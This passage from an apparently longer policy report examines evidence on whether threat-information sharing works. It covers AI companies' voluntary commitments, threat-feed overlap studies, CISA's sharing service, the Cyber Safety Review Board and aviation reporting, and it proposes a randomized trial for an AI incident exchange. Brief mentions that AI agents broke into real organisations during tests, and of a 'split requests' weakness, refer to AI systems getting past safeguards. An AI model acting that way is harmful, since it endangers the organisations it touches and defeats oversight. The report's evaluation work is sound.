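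Even the amount of information that AI developers share is unknown. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked instead for signs that companies had arrangements for sharing. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including one to share information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

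| Item on information sharing | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or other mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with a government | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies passed the first item because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. Wang and colleagues could not establish that members shared information on risks through the consortium, so they gave no credit for membership on the third item. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements allowing the institute to examine their models, passed the last item.

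A company could therefore score well by joining a forum and contributing nothing, and a company that shared a lot in private could score zero. The items also left room for judgement. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, compared with about half if they had scored at random. They settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% across all 30 items, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This is a rare comparison of members and non-members of a sharing body, but it covers what they publish, not how well they defend themselves. The forum's members include the largest developers, which have more staff to write public documents. Membership also earned a company credit for the item on sharing information about risks, although that item explains only about three of the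 34 percentage points between the groups.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic and Google. Models from all three companies later broke into real organisations during tests. The scores were never meant to predict these break-ins, and they don't show whether a company would warn its competitors when its agents first misbehaved.

### Information new to the recipient

Researchers can estimate how much a source adds by checking how much of its data already appears elsewhere. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) did this for 47 feeds of suspicious network addresses and eight feeds of malicious-file fingerprints, collected over almost eight months in 2017 and 2018. The feeds came from public lists, paid services and ThreatExchange, a Facebook platform on which hundreds of companies shared threat data.

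They sorted the addresses by the kind of attack and counted how many appeared in only one feed:

| Type of address | Share found in only one feed |
|---|---|
| Computers scanning the internet for weaknesses | 73% |
| Computers guessing passwords | 88% |
| Botnets, malware, remote attacks on software flaws, and spam | Over 97% in each category |

Data from 2016 were similar. This seems a strong argument for sharing, because nearly everything in the other feeds would be new to a company with only one.

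But the same result suggests that each feed misses most of what it is meant to detect. Suppose two feeds each list 1,000 attacking computers, and 40 computers are on both lists. The second feed has then found 4% of the computers on the first list. If it finds attackers independently of the first feed, it has probably found about 4% of all attackers, which implies a total of about 25,000. Together, the two feeds would list only 1,960 of them, or about 8%.

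Real feeds aren't independent. Two that monitor different countries will overlap less than chance would predict, which makes their coverage look worse than it is. Li and colleagues therefore checked the scanning feeds' coverage directly, using a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses. Ordinary users have no reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries many of them is probably scanning the internet. In three months the telescope detected 20.7 million scanners, and all the scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of them. Even among the busiest scanners, those that had contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10%.

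The result shows that pooling several incomplete lists can still leave a large gap. However, a company that misses a scanner hasn't necessarily missed a break-in, since many scanners never do more than scan.

Information can also be new because it's wrong. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one address that was not reachable on the internet when it was listed. Twenty-one feeds contained addresses used by popular websites such as GitHub and Dropbox. A company that blocked every address in those feeds could have cut its staff off from tools they needed.

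The largest file feed, from ThreatExchange, is harder to judge. It contained 944,257 fingerprints, almost none of which were in any other feed. When Li and colleagues looked up a sample of 80,000 in VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs, they found that only 12% had been flagged by even one program. The feed may have specialised in attacks on Facebook that antivirus companies rarely see, which would make it unusually valuable, or many of the files may have been harmless. Its lack of overlap with other feeds fits both explanations.

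Paying more doesn't remove the gap. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors of the kind that charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 hacking groups that both vendors said they were tracking, on average only 2.8% of the network addresses, 4.0% of the website names and 2.5% of the file fingerprints appeared in both feeds. The researchers also compared more recent indicators across all groups and found 44 in common, which the slower vendor listed on average more than a month after the faster one. That is a small sample, but a month is long enough for an attacker to move to a different server.

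The best evidence on a sharing community comes from the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which had more than 4,000 volunteer members and published a free list of malicious websites. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found in *Helping hands* that the coalition mostly combined sources the security industry already had. It kept false alarms low, but its list drifted towards ordinary phishing and other abuse, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of the entries related to COVID-19.

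The few COVID-related entries were more likely than the rest to be new. *Helping hands* reports that existing abuse-detection systems had already flagged 25.1% of them when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list. But most of the new entries did not concern COVID-19, the subject the coalition had been set up to address. Of every 10,000 sites on the list, about 4,200 were new, and only 100 to 270 of those concerned COVID-19.

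An AI exchange could face the same choice between sharing records like Marlow's and sharing another list of known attackers. The records would probably be new to more recipients, but the list would be easier to fill. The exchange could ask each recipient whether they already knew the information it sent.

### Action taken

For its 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 AIS participants whether the service was effective. Ten replied, all private organisations, and said it was useful for protecting their systems. The 7.4% response rate is too low to tell whether they were typical or just the most satisfied. CISA officials also said they used indicators from other agencies to reduce threats, but the report gives no example of an attack this stopped.

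Recipients can have good reasons not to act on the indicators they receive. Participants told CISA that the number of indicators bothered them less than the difficulty of picking out those relevant to their industry. Some had security devices that could store only a limited number. CISA has since added a score giving its opinion of each indicator, so participants can filter out the doubtful ones.

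In 2024 CISA stopped sending classified indicators to a small group of critical infrastructure companies, after sending 2,315 in 2023. It had decided that the indicators cost more in technology and staff "than any assumed successes warranted". The word "assumed" suggests that CISA had no count of the attacks the indicators had stopped.

The 14 security professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed for *A different cup of TI?* were also short of staff time. They used paid intelligence to detect attacks, understand threats, inform business decisions and make other employees more aware of security. They preferred small, carefully selected feeds because these wasted less of their analysts' time, and they worried much less about what such feeds might miss. One manager described phoning customers at two in the morning about critical alerts that often turned out to be false. Members of an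 exchange could therefore become less likely to act if it sends them more records.

One interviewee, who led a team at an oil and gas company, said the team quite often learned of threats from other companies in its industry before it heard from the vendors it paid. This is encouraging for ISACs, but it is one person's impression. The 14 interviewees worked in the Netherlands and Japan, and they are too few to show how common this experience is.

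Among the AI incidents of 2026, the clearest example of a recipient acting on shared information was Anthropic's search of its logs, but this followed a public admission by OpenAI rather than a confidential notice.

The US government also tried to turn individual incidents into recommendations for everyone. In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled partly on the board that investigates air accidents. Its members were federal officials and industry experts. It could not compel companies to give evidence or follow its advice.

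The board published three reviews: one in 2022 on a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component; one in 2023 on the extortion group Lapsus$; and one in 2024 on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In the third, the board called the intrusion preventable and made 25 recommendations. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the review and was acting on the 16 recommendations that applied to it.

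This is better evidence of action than a count of subscribers, because it links specific changes to a specific report. But it is Microsoft's own account, and the company was under heavy pressure from Congress and its government customers. It also doesn't show whether the changes made another intrusion less likely.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that had entered the networks of US telecommunications companies. It had not yet published its findings. The board would also have been an obvious choice to check, a few years later, which organisations had followed the earlier recommendations and whether they had suffered fewer intrusions.

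### Harm avoided

Unlike cybersecurity, aviation has a large and well-documented fall in harm. The FAA says the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits this partly to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry that studies safety data and agrees on improvements, and partly to new aircraft, regulations and other work. Because the figure measures risk rather than total deaths, growing traffic doesn't distort it. It doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from confidential reporting.

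The 1974 crash in Virginia helped to bring about NASA's reporting system. It also led the FAA to require large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are too close to the ground. If fewer aircraft then flew into mountains, the device, the reports or both could have been responsible. The reporting system was also open to every US airline from the start, so there was no comparison group without it.

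The effect of a single alert is easier to trace. If several pilots report that the markings at one airport are confusing, NASA can alert the airport. If the airport then repaints the markings and the reports stop, the alert probably helped. NASA has received well over a million reports and sent thousands of alerts, so there are many opportunities to trace a change this way. But adding up such changes doesn't give the number of accidents avoided, since most confusing markings never cause one. NASA also cautions that the number of voluntary reports doesn't measure how often something happens. A rise may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots trust the system.

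None of the cybersecurity studies above compares members of an ISAC with similar companies outside it. Such a comparison would have the same biases as comparing companies with and without a security control, since members may be attacked more often or notice more of their incidents. Members may also be larger and spend more on security, which would make the ISAC look more effective than it is. Companies outside the ISAC may benefit when members get a supplier to fix a flaw, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

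The study would also have to be very large. At the incident rate in the second SCRAM study, an 80% chance of detecting a control that halves the risk requires about 700 companies in each group. If ISAC membership reduced the rate by a tenth, which would still be worthwhile, the same chance of detecting the effect would require about 22,000 companies in each group.

None of the studies above measures:

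- how many intrusions a sharing body prevented
- what it cost to prevent each one
- how often a company that receives a record of an AI failure changes a control
- whether a control that worked at one company also works at those that copy it

An exchange could measure the last two without waiting for incidents. Suppose an exchange with 160 members sends Marlow's record to a randomly chosen half of them, and to the other half a month later. Just before the second mailing, every member runs a set of tests on its agents, including one for split requests. The other tests are included so that the set doesn't reveal the new weakness to members that haven't yet received the record.

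If 40% of the uninformed members fail that test and only 20% of the informed ones do, the difference is very probably due to the record, because who received it first was decided at random. With 80 members in each half, the exchange would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. It would learn whether recipients had closed the gap, but not how many incidents the record had prevented.

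However, half the members stay exposed for an extra month. That delay would be hard to justify for a weakness attackers were already using, but easier for one like Marlow's, which a company found in its own tests. An exchange with too few analysts to brief all its members at once would have to make some wait anyway, and could choose the order by lot.
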